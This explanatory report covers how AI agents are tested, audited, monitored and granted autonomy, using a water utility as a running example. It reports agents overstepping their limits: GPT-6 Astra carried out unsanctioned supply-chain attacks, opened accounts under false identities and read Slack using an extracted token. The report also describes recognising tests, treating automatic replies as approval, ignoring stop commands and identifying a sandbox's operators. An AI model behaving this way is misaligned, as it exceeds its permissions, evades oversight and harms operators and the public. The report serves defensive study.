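A sandbox trial lets an agent do realistic work without real consequences, provided its actions stay inside the sandbox. AISI deliberately left the internet open in its July tests, and its agents acted against real people. The programmer Simon Willison found that "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Even a more restricted sandbox can give an agent a lot of information about the organisation running it. In April 2026, AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in such a sandbox. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the organisation, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline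 of some of AISI's research.

Organisations can test an agent more cheaply by replaying past work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn of the earlier conversations, using simulated tools. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages. If Astra handled 10,000 tasks a day and was flagged at the same rate, it would receive about six serious flags a day.

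The water company could replay last year's repair requests in the same way. It would learn how the agent handles ordinary requests but little about attacks, because few of last year's requests were hostile. The simulated tools may also respond differently from the real ones.

Production records avoid that problem because the tasks, tools and users are real. But they don't include attacks that haven't happened or failures that nobody noticed. They can also make an agent that has only drafted work orders look more reliable than it is. If a planner corrected one draft in fifty, the repairs went well partly because of the planner, and the company would lose that protection if it let the agent act alone.

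An outside audit adds a judgement from people who don't build or sell the agent. Its depth depends on the developer's cooperation. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Irregular thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing and said the depth of its own evaluation reflected that commitment. An audit of the model also doesn't cover the tools, data and permissions that the water company adds.

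### Measuring an agent's security

An agent can book the right crew after trying to open the payroll on the way. Qi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the process as well as the outcome, and using both to decide whether to release an agent. Dehghantanha proposes eight metrics, most of which an operator can calculate from the agent's logs. The unsafe action rate (UAR) counts test scenarios, and the policy adherence rate (PAR) counts actions:

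$$\text{UAR}=\frac{\text{scenarios with a policy violation}}{\text{all scenarios}} \qquad \text{PAR}=\frac{\text{actions that follow policy}}{\text{all actions}}$$

If an agent goes through 200 scenarios, takes 20 actions in each, and breaks policy once in each of 10 scenarios, its UAR is 5% (10 of 200 scenarios) and its PAR is 99.75% (3,990 of 4,000 actions). Both figures are correct, but a vendor will probably advertise the PAR because it looks better.

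| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Out-of-role action rate | Share of actions that the agent's written role doesn't allow |
| Privilege-escalation distance | Fewest steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action |
| Retrieval risk score | Average risk of the documents the agent retrieved, weighted by how much it relied on each |
| Time-to-contain | Time from the start of an incident until someone or something stops it |
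| Patch half-life | Time until half of the vulnerable installations have a fix |
| Cost-exploit susceptibility | Money an attacker can be expected to make the agent waste in a set period |

Some of these measures can mislead. Privilege-escalation distance counts all steps equally, so three unchecked steps score better than a single step guarded by a strict payment rule. The retrieval risk score can stay low when a dangerous document is mixed with harmless ones. If the agent relies on a hostile email for a tenth of its answer and the email's risk is 0.9 out of 1, the email adds only 0.09 to the score.

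Time-to-contain may be the most useful metric for a small utility because a drill can measure it. Staff start something harmless but abnormal, such as an agent repeating the same search endlessly, and time how long a person or an automatic switch takes to stop it. Dehghantanha advises reporting the slowest cases along with the median, since one incident that goes unnoticed for a weekend can matter more than twenty that are stopped quickly.

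Dehghantanha also proposes blocking a new version if its UAR rises by more than two percentage points for any type of attack, and suggests about 100 trials per type. With so few trials, the rule would often block a version that hadn't become worse. If the true rate is 10% for both versions and the trials are independent, chance alone will produce a rise of more than two points over a quarter of the time. Clearly distinguishing a two-point rise from chance variation would take about 1,800 trials of each version.

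Dehghantanha sets three rules to protect the grading: the agent must never grade itself, testers should reset its memory between trials, and people should check 10–20% of the automatic grades. Even then, two companies' figures are comparable only if the companies use similar scenarios and agree on what counts as unsafe.

### What a clean record proves

The rule that limited what two trouble-free years at a plant could prove also applies to an agent that has passed every trial. If the agent fails each trial independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that the clean record doesn't rule out, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

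$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would fail 100 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials can't show that.

| Clean trials | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures at 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
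| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 11 million | 0.00003% | 1 a year |

Few operators can run 11 million realistic trials, but they can narrow an agent's permissions so that fewer of its actions could do serious harm. If the water company's agent places only ten large orders a day and everything else it does is easy to reverse, 300 trials of large orders without a failure are enough to show that serious failures are unlikely to happen more than about once every ten days. Showing the same without narrowing the agent's permissions would take a thousand times as many trials.

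A single failure in $n$ trials raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$. A vendor may prefer to fix the fault and report a clean second run, which is legitimate if that run uses new trials. If it repeats the old ones, it mainly shows that the vendor fixed the faults it already knew about.

The trials must also be independent. Testers often write 30 scenarios and run each ten times, for 300 trials. If the result depends almost entirely on the scenario, those 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the bound is closer to 10%.

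The bound applies only to inputs drawn at random from the same mix as the test, so it is meaningless against an adaptive attacker. Suppose one message in 10,000 makes the agent fail. A random test of 300 messages has a 97% chance of including no such message, but an attacker searches for one and keeps using it. A determined attacker's success rate is better evidence here.

An unrepresentative test is just as misleading when there is no attacker. OpenAI measured 0% for Astra in very hard hacking tasks, using a test with two planted services, and notes that this gives limited evidence about other tasks. AISI got a very different result when it offered the same model a different temptation.

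### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a test of 100 simulated scenarios, each run five times. GPT-6 Astra had to solve a hard hacking challenge against a stated target. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and most runs began with a summary of many failed attempts. Other AI models simulated every tool and website, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did reached a real system.

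A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target uses. In a typical run, Astra found that part of the target's software seemed to come from a public project. Although nobody had suggested such an attack, it wrote malicious code for the project, tried to open an account under a false identity, and submitted the code for the maintainer's approval, sometimes after sending a few harmless contributions.

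*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never completed one, but it faced fewer scenarios.

These rates should be much lower in ordinary use, because AISI switched off the cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour and wrote the scenarios to provoke it. But some runs reached their limit while the model was still trying to create an account, and more of them might have ended in an attack if they had had more time.

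Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs of these scenarios, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automatic reply always told Astra to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no person had written it.

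The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Full attacks in these ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

A utility can't use 29.2% to predict how its own agent will behave. It doesn't ask its agent to hack anything, and it would buy the model with its safeguards on. The test is more useful as a guide to what a buyer should check:

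- The newer model did worse here, although OpenAI's tests found it better behaved than Sol overall. Both findings can be true, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an upgrade improves every kind of behaviour.
- A clear statement of scope costs almost nothing and prevented most of the attacks, but a limit that still fails in 8% of runs needs software behind it.
- An automatic "continue" message can undo the benefit of an agent that asks first. The buyer should find out what the agent receives when it asks for approval and nobody answers.
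- The safeguards matter a great deal, so the buyer should test the product as it will actually run, with the same safeguards and settings.

The test also changed. OpenAI had reported results from an earlier version, in which Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and revised its measurements. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a buyer who read only the first, less than a month earlier, would have seen a lower rate for the same model.

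### When a model recognises a test

AISI improved the simulation because Astra often detected that it was fake. Detecting a test is called evaluation awareness, and it can make test results a poor guide to a model's behaviour in real use. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the high setting.

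A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share $a$ of the trials, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves at rate $r$ in the rest. The test will then show a rate of

$$(1-a)\,r$$

If a model misbehaves in 2% of the trials it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does, the measured rate depends on how many it recognises. The rate is 1% if it recognises half the trials and 0.1% if it recognises 95% of them, although its behaviour in deployment is the same.

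A clean record is also weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that false data would do. The $3/n$ rule would put its failure rate below 0.015%. But if the model had recognised 99% of the runs as a test and behaved well for that reason, only 200 runs would count as evidence, and the bound would rise to 1.5%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence about the model either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and there was so little time for testing.

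A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse, because attacking a fake target seems harmless. Astra sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking in AISI's test. However, Souly and colleagues point out that this may not have been the real cause, and that Astra could be wrong about what was fake. It once declared a 64-character string artificial because it had counted only 63 characters. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. An agent that makes such mistakes in a plant could treat live equipment as a simulation.

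Testers can look for signs that a model knows it is being tested in the reasoning it writes before it acts, but a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences it. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A transcript with no mention of a test is therefore only weak evidence that the model thought the situation was real.

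More realistic tests can reduce signs that a model knows it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed its staff's tasks, Astra showed such signs in 9.6% of runs, a much smaller share than in Apollo's tests. OpenAI also had another model pick the genuine record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Among tasks in which neither model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness doesn't explain Astra's advantage.

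Operators have an advantage over developers because they can test the agent during its normal work. The water company could add a few invented repair requests to the real ones each week and check how the agent handles them. The invented requests would have to be safe to carry out, which limits how much the company can learn about dangerous behaviour.

### Audits without agreed standards

Two competent auditors can reach different conclusions about the same agent because nobody has settled what an audit should cover. Al-Refai and colleagues find that power systems, vehicles, computing and communications all lack standard ways to evaluate trust in agents. They want a common framework similar to aviation's graded certification, which requires stronger evidence for components whose failure could be catastrophic.

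The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted for their July 2026 agenda ranked audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance among AI security priorities, and specifications for top-tier red teaming second in cost-effectiveness. Such specifications would define the skill and methods required of the simulated attackers, so that a buyer could distinguish a month of expert work from an afternoon with an automated tool.

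Three of the researchers work for the security-testing company Irregular, and two of them co-founded it and own shares in it. The agenda discloses that both recommendations match Irregular's services and could expand its market. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the method favoured those with a stake in the result.

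The conflict is a reason to be cautious about the exact rankings. Other evidence also supports the need for standards, including the gap between OpenAI's 0% and AISI's 29.2% for the same model. Both organisations described their tests clearly, but buyers have no agreed way to decide which result should carry more weight.

Choosing who pays for an audit involves a compromise between independence and access. A vendor that pays can give the auditor full access to its product, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A buyer who pays avoids this problem but can rarely examine the model. Government institutes don't depend on fees, but CAISI and AISI have worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, which let the developer influence what they can examine. Laws requiring developers to allow audits could change that.

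### Certificates, trust scores and insurance

A buyer may get a certificate, a score or an insurance policy instead of an audit report. The value of each depends on what was examined, who paid for the examination and how soon the result goes out of date. The table describes the usual arrangement, but individual schemes can differ.

| Form of assurance | What it examines | Who usually pays | What makes it out of date |
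|---|---|---|---|
| Product certificate | One version of a product in a stated configuration | The vendor | A new model, tool or setting |
| Management-standard certificate | How an organisation assigns responsibility, handles risk and keeps records | The organisation seeking it | Staff no longer following the procedures |
| Trust score | Whatever the scorer chose to combine | The vendor or subscribers | A change in the product or the formula |
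| Insurance policy | The chance and size of the claims it covers | The operator | Renewal, or a major change in the risk |

Of these, a product certificate comes closest to evidence about the agent itself. It is useful if it names the model version, the tools, the permissions and the attacks the tester tried, because the water company can then tell whether it covers the agent it is about to install. An agent certified to read email, for example, may not have been tested with the power to place orders.

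An expiry date alone is a poor guide to whether an agent's certificate still applies, because agents change so often. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised its system card on three later dates that month, correcting figures and updating tests. By the start of December, AISI was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra. A three-year certificate would span many versions of the model. It would be safer for a certificate to lapse whenever the model or its permissions change, and by a fixed date at the latest, because attackers improve even when the agent stays the same.

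Certification to a management standard gives the buyer evidence about the vendor's organisation. A vendor that follows the standard should know who approved each release and be able to find the records after an incident. But it can follow its procedures and still approve an agent that fails under attack, so the certificate can't replace a test of the product.

Trust scores save buyers time but can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a scorer averages four ratings out of 100: 98 for privacy, 97 for reliability, 95 for documentation and 30 for resistance to prompt injection. The overall score is a respectable 80. But the water company's purchasing agent reads strangers' emails, so the company should base its decision on the prompt injection rating. A score is useful for drawing up a shortlist if the buyer can see the ratings behind it.

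An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to examine an agent more closely than a scorer might. But it prices only the losses it covers, so a low premium could accompany a large public risk. In the earlier example of a $100m incident with a 0.5% yearly chance, the utility bore $10m of the loss and the public bore $90m. An insurer covering the utility's share would expect to pay $50,000 a year, while the public's expected loss would be $450,000 a year.

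Insurers also need past claims to estimate future ones, and agents have a short history that each new model makes less relevant. A cautious insurer may exclude losses caused by AI, so an operator should read the exclusions before it treats a policy as a sign of confidence. An insurer that covers fifty utilities using the same model could face claims from all of them at once, at a total cost of $500m, so it has a strong reason to ask each utility which model its agent runs on.

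## How an operator decides what an agent may do

An operator has to use test results, certificates and its own experience to decide what a particular agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it may never do. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the other Five Eyes countries wrote their May 2026 guidance partly to help with such decisions. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that the guidance contains more than 100 recommendations.

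### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The agencies divide the risks of agents into five groups. The table applies these groups to the water company, except for the uptime example, which comes from the agencies.

| Risk group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | The scheduling agent can open payroll because someone gave it a manager's role |
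| Design and configuration | Someone sets up the system insecurely | The company installs a calendar plugin without checking what it can access |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread a failure | A false stock report leads a second agent to cancel an order |
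| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Three agents handle a wrong payment, and their separate logs don't show where the error began |

To contain these risks, the agencies recommend progressive deployment, in which an organisation expands an agent's access and autonomy in phases and withdraws them after failures. People approve high-impact actions in advance. An agent that is uncertain stops and refers the matter to a person, and the organisation can restore an earlier version that behaved well. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

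The guidance is a list of practices, so an operator has to arrange them into a procedure. The operator can first ask whether the job needs an agent, then classify the actions the agent could take, set its permissions, run a limited trial, and finally extend, maintain or withdraw its autonomy.

### Choosing the job and classifying the actions

The agencies suggest that organisations consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. The water company doesn't need an agent to book the same inspection every quarter, because a script can do that. An agent is more useful when the fault history, spare parts and crew rota all affect the plan.

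Britain's NCSC also wants organisations to decide at this point who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. At a small utility, one person may hold several of these roles, but the person who can stop the agent needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

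The operator next classifies each action by the impact of a mistake, the likelihood of one and whether staff can reverse it. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Reversible? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a station's fault history | Low | Low | Yes, unless the data leaks | Agent acts alone |
| Draft a work order | Low | Moderate | Yes | Agent acts alone |
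| Issue an order for a routine inspection | Low | Low | Until the crew sets out | Agent acts alone after a trial |
| Issue an order that shuts down a station's last working pump | High | Moderate | Until work begins | A person approves each one |
| Delete maintenance records | High | Low | Only from a separate backup | Agent has no permission |

Combining the three ratings into one score can hide the worst cases. On a scale of 1 to 5, deleting the records might score 5 for impact, 1 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of reversal, which multiply to 25. Drafting an order with the wrong part might score 2, 4 and 3, which multiply to 24. These actions need different treatment despite their similar scores. A safer rule is to require approval for any high-impact action that staff can't reverse, or to prohibit it, however unlikely a mistake seems.

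Reversibility also depends on how soon someone checks the agent's work. If the agent issues an order at 5 p.m. for a crew that leaves at 7 a.m., the company has 14 hours to cancel it. A planner who checks new orders every evening can catch a mistake in that time, which a check every Friday would usually miss.

The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably misjudge the risk as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent treated this as a routine request, looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to someone else.

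The operator then sets permissions to match the classes. The agencies suggest separate roles, such as a "Reader" that gathers information and an "Actuator" that makes changes, with clear boundaries between them. They also say agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

### A maintenance agent in three stages

Suppose the water company introduces its maintenance agent in stages. The agent first reads records, then drafts work orders, and finally issues some of them. The thresholds in this example are invented, and the company would need to write down its own before the trial starts.

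| Stage | Evidence required first | What reverses the step |
|---|---|---|
| Reads copied maintenance records | A test confirms that its account can't change anything; a red team has tried to make it leak data | It tries to open records outside its list: suspend it and investigate |
| Drafts work orders, which a planner issues | At least 190 of 200 answers about past faults match the records | Hostile text changes a draft, or more than one draft in 20 is wrong in a month: return to reading |
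| Issues routine orders itself | Three months and 1,200 drafts, with fewer than one in 50 wrong and none unsafe; a new red-team test; a drill in which staff stop it and cancel its orders | One unsafe order, two wrong orders in a month or a new model: return to drafting |

An order is unsafe here if it would leave a station without a working pump, which software can check against the station's records. Even if none of the 1,200 drafts is unsafe, the true rate could be as high as 0.25%, by the rule for clean records given earlier. At 5,000 orders a year, that would be about 12 unsafe orders. Because the trial alone can't rule this out, the company configures the work-order system to reject any order from the agent that would shut down a station's last working pump, and the planner handles those jobs.

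Counting wrong drafts is harder, because the planner has to notice them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect habit instead of growing trust. The company could measure this by planting 50 drafts with known mistakes, marked so that the system can't issue them. If the planner catches 30 of the 50, or 60%, and corrects 2% of the genuine drafts, the agent's real error rate is about 3.3%:

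$$\frac{0.02}{0.60}\approx 0.033$$

That is one draft in 30, so the agent hasn't met the standard of one in 50. The company should keep it at the drafting stage, even though it would have looked close to passing if judged only by the planner's corrections.

Written criteria matter most when the result is disappointing. By the end of a three-month trial, the company has paid for the agent and planners have reorganised their work around it, so a manager has good reasons to accept one in 30 as close enough. Where possible, software should also withdraw permissions automatically. The agencies recommend triggers that do this when an agent behaves unexpectedly, so that staff don't first have to debate whether the event counts.

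### How much human approval can catch

Having a person approve every action takes far more time than having them approve only those with a high impact. Suppose the water company's agents make a total of 400 requests a day, and each takes two minutes to check. Reviewing them all takes 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours. If only the 5% with a high impact need approval, reviewing those 20 requests takes 40 minutes.

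People also get worse at reviewing an agent's actions when they have to review all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who supervised a coding agent. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which the testers refused 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

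The testers weren't working on their own code and knew they were in a study, so a plant engineer would probably be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these prompts. These caveats don't easily explain why the same kind of tester did so much worse late in a session.

As a rough comparison, suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. If the dangerous requests are spread evenly, reviewing all 400 requests catches 6.5% of them. Reviewing only the 20 high-impact requests catches 17% of the dangerous ones in that group, so the shorter review catches more if the company's classification puts at least 38% of all dangerous requests there. Even with a perfect classification, the reviewer would miss about five out of six dangerous requests at these rates, so the company also has to improve the review itself.

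Even a fresh reviewer can show automation bias, a tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough scrutiny. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or publicly announcing the user's trip, went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action approved these seven 40% of the time, although the whole study took only about 11 minutes.

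Some of those approvals were reasonable. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. The study can't distinguish automation bias from liking the extra help, and it tested consumer tasks rather than control-room work.

Yan also had people set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. This group blocked 40% of excessive actions, while people who had no rules and decided on each action individually blocked 60%. Yan assigned some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An operator could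 write a policy that marks most kinds of action "ask" and still leave those decisions to whoever is on shift.

Approval prompts can be hard to judge even for a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A planner should instead see what an order would do, such as "takes the spare pump at Station 12 out of service until Thursday", and how long they have to cancel it.

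People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to its separate steps. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of single permission requests. Users reject some plans over taste, so this doesn't prove that they catch more of the dangerous ones, but it suggests that they read them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review as an alternative to approving each action, along with having agents flag uncertainty and irreversible steps. The planner could review next week's schedule once instead of reviewing a hundred orders separately.

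The choice of reviewer matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. A maintenance manager with a target for closing jobs quickly would be a poor reviewer.

An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an attacker who hides one malicious request among routine ones. When the system sent 88% of routine requests to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 routine requests. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine requests. Turan assumed a rate at which the reviewer tires, so the simulation illustrates the danger of flooding a reviewer with requests but doesn't measure it in real people.

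### When an agent is faster than its reviewers

If an agent issues one work order a second and a planner takes ten minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, it will have issued 600 orders by then. If the work-order system accepts only 20 orders an hour from the agent, only three or four will get through. This limit barely affects normal work, because the agent needs to issue only about 20 orders a day. A rate limit doesn't help when a single action is catastrophic, such as the command that deleted PocketOS's database. Only denying the agent permission or checking the command before it ran would have helped.

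Software can check an agent's actions as fast as the agent proposes them. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files freely and edit files in its own project, where programmers can undo changes. A second AI model reviews most other actions before they run. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor a hostile web page can influence it directly.

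Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the model missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. In the experiment with paid testers, a later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

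Anthropic nevertheless advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A utility can combine the two methods by having software check routine actions and a person review the few that could cause serious harm. With only a few to review, the person has enough time to check them properly.

The operator also needs to limit retries after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way after someone denies a request, and the rules may not cover the next route. In auto mode, Claude Code stops working autonomously after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The water company could use a lower limit, since its agent should rarely have a legitimate reason to retry a refused order.

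### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

An agent may not stop when told to. Yan describes a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. An operator therefore needs a switch outside the agent that blocks its tool calls and cancels its keys. The switch should also stop any other agents the agent has created and disable any triggers that could restart it.

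Stopping an agent abruptly can leave work half done. If the agent has scheduled a pump to go out of service but hasn't booked the crew, someone has to find and finish that job. The agencies recommend designing systems to keep partly working during a failure, so the company might first stop the agent from issuing orders but let it keep drafting them. If there are signs of an attack, the company should stop the agent completely.

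Rollback can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent or reversing what it did, and the company needs both. If a faulty update leads to 40 wrong orders overnight, returning to last month's version prevents more of them but leaves those 40 in the system. Staff can cancel them together only if the system has labelled every order with the agent's name and version. Staff may also need to restore the agent's memory, or the old version could load a false note that the new one saved.

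On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published practices for incidents in which an agent exceeds its limits without being told to. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include having ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and restarting them only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied. The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but operators can use them too. After such an incident, the maintenance agent should restart at an earlier stage, because the incident has weakened the evidence that it was ready for the stage it had reached.

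### Is the low-risk rule too strict or too vague?

The agencies' low-risk rule, taken literally, excludes a lot of useful work. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarises it as using agents only where strictly necessary. Mondaq's lawyers read it less strictly, and think organisations should weigh the recommendations against business priorities, the pace of innovation and their own tolerance for risk. Neither rejects the rule, but an operator that follows Mondaq could justify much more ambitious uses of agents than one that follows ITPro.

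The agencies urge caution because agents can act in ways their designers didn't foresee, current tests only partly capture real conditions, and controls designed for people don't always work for software that acts alone. Until practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, an assumption the incidents of 2026 support.

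The complaint that the guidance is vague is stronger. The guidance sets no threshold for low risk. It also recommends that high-stakes actions require human approval as well as agreement among several agents, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. This is compatible with limiting agents to low-risk tasks if those tasks can include an occasional high-stakes action, but the agencies don't explain this.

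Judging an agent's risk by its task alone can also be misleading. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* describes the theft in August 2025 of access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI agent that chats with sales prospects. The attackers used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations, even though chatting with customers sounds harmless. Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, argues that few US federal agencies can list everything their agents can reach. He doesn't object to the low-risk rule, but an organisation without such a list can't tell whether it is following the rule.

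The water company could make the rule more precise by considering the worst outcome the agent could cause with all its access, whether through error or attack. A task would be low-risk if that outcome would cost less than a stated amount and staff could reverse it before anyone was harmed. Drafting work orders would easily qualify. Issuing routine orders would qualify only because the work-order system protects the last working pump and limits the number of orders. Setting a chlorine dose would not qualify unless an independent safety system could prevent the harm.

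A company that goes beyond the guidance should record why. The guidance is advisory, but it is likely to influence what courts and regulators consider reasonable care, according to National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026).

### Cyber defence, where waiting is costly

The case for autonomy is strongest when an attack can move faster than a person can approve a response. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agents give attackers more speed and scale but no new techniques, much as the NCSC found in Britain. John Harmon of Elastic told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Elastic sells defensive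 software, but if the figure is roughly right, an analyst who takes 15 minutes to approve a response will often be too late.

In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies urged defenders to use AI to "move faster and more effectively", in a statement covered by Information Age's *Call to action*. This is in tension with their May advice, because a defensive agent needs broad access to sensitive systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed both concerns on 24 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses, require approval for high-impact actions, and make sure they can halt agents and reverse their actions.

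That advice leaves operators to decide which defensive actions can't wait. Suppose an alarm is genuine with probability $p$. Acting at once prevents a further loss of $L$ if it is genuine, and costs $c$ if it is false. The agent should act without approval when

$$pL>(1-p)c \quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{c+L}$$

Suppose that disconnecting a device immediately saves $50,000 if the alarm is genuine (all figures here are invented). Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work, so the agent should act even if there is only a 0.4% chance that the alarm is genuine. Disconnecting a treatment plant's controller by mistake might cost $500,000, so the agent would need to be 91% sure. An attacker could also trigger a false alarm to get the controller disconnected.

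The classes that govern maintenance work can therefore also govern defence. The water company could let a security agent isolate laptops and suspend office accounts without approval, up to perhaps ten an hour, so that a mistake doesn't lock out the whole staff. The company would exempt the accounts that duty engineers need in an emergency. For anything connected to the plant, the agent would be allowed only to raise an alarm. An engineer who knows whether the pumps can run safely without the controller would decide whether to disconnect it.

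## How AI developers restrict the release of their models

Before a water company can decide what an agent may do, a developer has to decide whether to release the model behind it, to whom, and with which abilities. The largest developers decide this under policies they write themselves. Each policy names dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and sets a capability threshold for each one, which is the level that calls for stronger safeguards. The developer tests each new model against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the developer needs to have those safeguards in place before going ahead, and can restrict, delay or withhold the model.

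### Thresholds and what they require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a model that can hack may do damage from inside the laboratory.

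According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the broad goal. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", which leaves a lot to judgement. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

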